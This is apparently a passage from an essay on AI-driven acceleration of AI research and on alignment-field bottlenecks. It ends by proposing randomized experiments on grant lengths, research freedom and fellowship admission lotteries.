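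OpenAI figures published in November show that agents completed without help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of the time at writing the complex code that runs finished models. Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). That figure is for August and relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

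Progress in AI capabilities seems to have sped up. After investigating Anthropic for 11 weeks, METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The evaluators saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks.

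So a shortage of labour was probably slowing this kind of research, and the labour that helped was mostly skilled work under human direction. But labour was not the only limit. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that researchers would have to work about five times as fast to double progress. If the relationship is a simple power law, progress rises with labour speed to the power 0.43, so doubling labour speed yields only 2^0.43 ≈ 1.35 times the progress. Anthropic's estimate implies an even weaker link, since the company thought doubling progress would take about ten times the productivity gain it had observed.

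It is uncertain how much of this carries over to alignment. Lorica notes that much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which the central alignment problems mostly lack. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that leading agents performed poorly when the research had no fixed target, although they are improving fast enough that this may soon change. OpenAI warns that alignment may not keep pace with its models' abilities.

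In scientific programming, AI seems to be shifting the bottleneck from producing work to checking it. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a field report by OpenAI and academic partners on using coding agents to update ageing research tools. Much of the work moved from writing code to verifying results.

If alignment research changes in the same way, it will need more people with good judgement and fewer who carry out someone else's plan. Employers told MATS they expect this within two to five years. Senior engineers already get more from AI tools than junior ones, because they notice when the code is badly designed. The shift could worsen the field's shortage of senior people, since employers would have less reason to hire the juniors who might replace them.

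AI could also relieve some of the pressure on mentors. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix problems with their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as people turned to coding agents, and one team stopped holding them. Mentors who spend less time helping with debugging have more time to discuss which experiments are worth running.

None of this settles whether alignment research lacks able people. If AI labour doubles the speed of capabilities research but does nothing for the central alignment problems, supporters of the talent explanation will say those problems need rare insight. Their opponents can say the companies assigned the labour to work that was easy to score. To decide between them, someone would have to give the same amount of AI labour to people pursuing very different approaches and have judges whom both sides trusted assess the results.

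### An experiment with grant lengths

Neither *Talent Constraints* nor MATS's interviews measure how grant terms affect alignment research. The figures on MATS graduates come closest to measuring a programme's effect, but they don't separate what the fellowship did for people from how well MATS chose them.

A large funder could run a much better test. It would choose 200 researchers it already wanted to support and pay them all the same amount per year. Half of them, chosen at random, would get one-year renewable grants, and the other half would get four-year grants. Within each half, 50 people chosen at random could change direction freely, while the other 50 would have to stick to the project they proposed. This would separate the effects of time, freedom and money, which the HHMI study couldn't do. The comparisons of grant length and freedom would each have 100 people per side.

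At $150,000 per person, the experiment would cost up to $30 million a year, less than 2% of what Manifund expects the field's funders to give in 2026. Most of the $30 million would go to the same researchers even without the experiment.

Measuring the results would be harder than funding the grants. The funder could ask experts to rate each person's best work without telling them which grant the person had. The experts should include people who share Wentworth's view of the field and people who reject it, and the funder should report each group's ratings separately. If both groups rated the work done on longer grants more highly, that would be much more convincing than a citation count. The funder should also record abandoned projects and changes of topic, just as Azoulay and colleagues counted flops as well as hits.

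With 100 people in each group, a standard test has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations. That is a fairly large effect, enough to move an average researcher to about the 66th percentile. The experiment could easily miss a smaller but still worthwhile effect.

Fellowships could run a cheaper test of whether they reject able people. A programme with more good applicants than places could fill its last 20 places by lottery from the next 100 people on its list, then follow all 100 for several years. Comparing the winners' careers with the losers' would show how much the fellowship helps. The programme could also compare the winners with the fellows it chose in the normal way, to see how much its selection adds. If the winners did as well as those fellows, the programme would probably be turning away many people as good as those it accepts.

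Neither experiment could rule out the most extreme version of the talent explanation. If only one researcher in a thousand can make progress on the central problems, a random group of 200 has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.999^200) of including at least one. Even then, the group's average result would be almost no evidence of what that person could do with a longer grant.

Within a year, the funder would know from the experiment with grant lengths whether people with four-year grants chose harder problems and gave up more projects. If they didn't, longer grants alone would be unlikely to fix the problem Wentworth describes. Even if they did, any improvement in results might not appear until 2031.
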